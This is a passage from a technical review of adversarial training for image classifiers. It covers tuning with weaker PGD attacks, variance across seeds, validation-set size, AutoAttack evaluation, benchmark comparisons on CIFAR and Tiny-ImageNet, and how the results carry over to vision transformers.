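Tuning takes a lot of compute because every trial is a full adversarial training run, but trials can use a weaker attack. Across configurations, error rates after training with 5 or 10 PGD steps correlated with those after 20-step training at 0.8 or higher, and usually above 0.9. One-step training predicted the 20-step results less reliably, with correlations as low as 0.53 at larger budgets. Letting an automatic search vary the number of steps made the search up to 2.1 times as fast. Mendes and colleagues did not vary weight decay,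 and they trained for at most 16 epochs, too few to show much about robust overfitting.

### Seeds, validation images and the test attack

A single run of each method is rarely enough to compare them. Gowal and colleagues measured a spread of 0.23 points, which implies that two single runs of the same method differ by more than 0.65 points about one time in twenty. Averaging five runs of each lowers that threshold to about 0.3 points.

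Some methods vary far more between runs. Pan and Yao's benchmark of fast adversarial training includes ELLE, a single-step method that penalizes curvature in the loss. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures, so the result of a single run could depend heavily on the seed.

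Choosing settings and checkpoints requires images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images for this on each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. At around 50% accuracy, a score on 1,000 images has a sampling error of 1.6 points. A score that precise is good enough to avoid a collapsed checkpoint, but the choice between two settings that differ by half a point is largely chance. A larger validation set reduces the error but leaves fewer images for training.

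The final test then needs AutoAttack or something equally strong. In the benchmark, a single-step method called SSAT scored 51.46% under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, less than three points below PGD training with weight averaging. Under AutoAttack it scored 38.33%, and the gap grew to twelve points. Even strong tests cover only some kinds of attacker. Zimmer and Karame (2025) found in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that lower learning rates improved robustness to attacks transferred from another model, while higher rates improved robustness to attacks that repeatedly query the model.

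The benchmark meets most of these requirements, and it also fixes the optimizer, weight decay and label smoothing for every method. Under these conditions, the leading methods have similar robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PGD training with weight averaging reaches 26.90% under AutoAttack, and LIET, the best single-step method, reaches 26.64% in about a third of the time. PGD training listed without averaging scores 5.5 points lower than the version with it, and this gap is nearly as large as the one on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues gained only 1.4 points from averaging, so the two versions may also differ in other ways.

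However, identical settings can suit some methods better than others. NuAT, another single-step method, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy varied by 14 points between runs. Settings chosen for CIFAR-100 might have prevented this. According to *SORA*, several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network to avoid collapse, which defeats the purpose of fast training. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method works without such tuning, and a fully tuned comparison could produce a different ranking.

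### Larger datasets and transformers

Pang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply beyond CIFAR-10, and the best weight decay does vary widely between datasets, so a new dataset needs its own search. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the best fixed value for a ResNet-18 was 0.0000005 on SVHN and 0.005, ten thousand times larger, on a dataset of flowers. For a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, it was 0.00211, about four times the CIFAR-10 default.

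Weight averaging and low-compute tuning attacks transfer better to other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD training with weight averaging beat PGD training without it by 2.7 points, a smaller gap than on the CIFAR datasets but still larger than most differences between attack designs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Mendes and colleagues found that every lower-compute attack, including the one-step attack, had a correlation above 0.95 with PGD-20. Their small perturbation budgets, 2/255 and 4/255, probably helped.

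Some of these settings have different effects in transformers. Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image and works the same way in training and testing, so the choice between train and eval mode doesn't affect it. They are usually trained with AdamW, where a weight decay of 0.0005 has a very different effect than it does with SGD.

Results for convolutional networks and transformers agree on data augmentation. Gowal and colleagues found that RandAugment, which applies strong random changes to images, lowered a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 50.80% to 47.37%, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* also favours weak augmentation. But Mendes and colleagues, like Pan and Yao, tested only convolutional networks, so their results are a poor basis for choosing a transformer's learning rate or weight decay.
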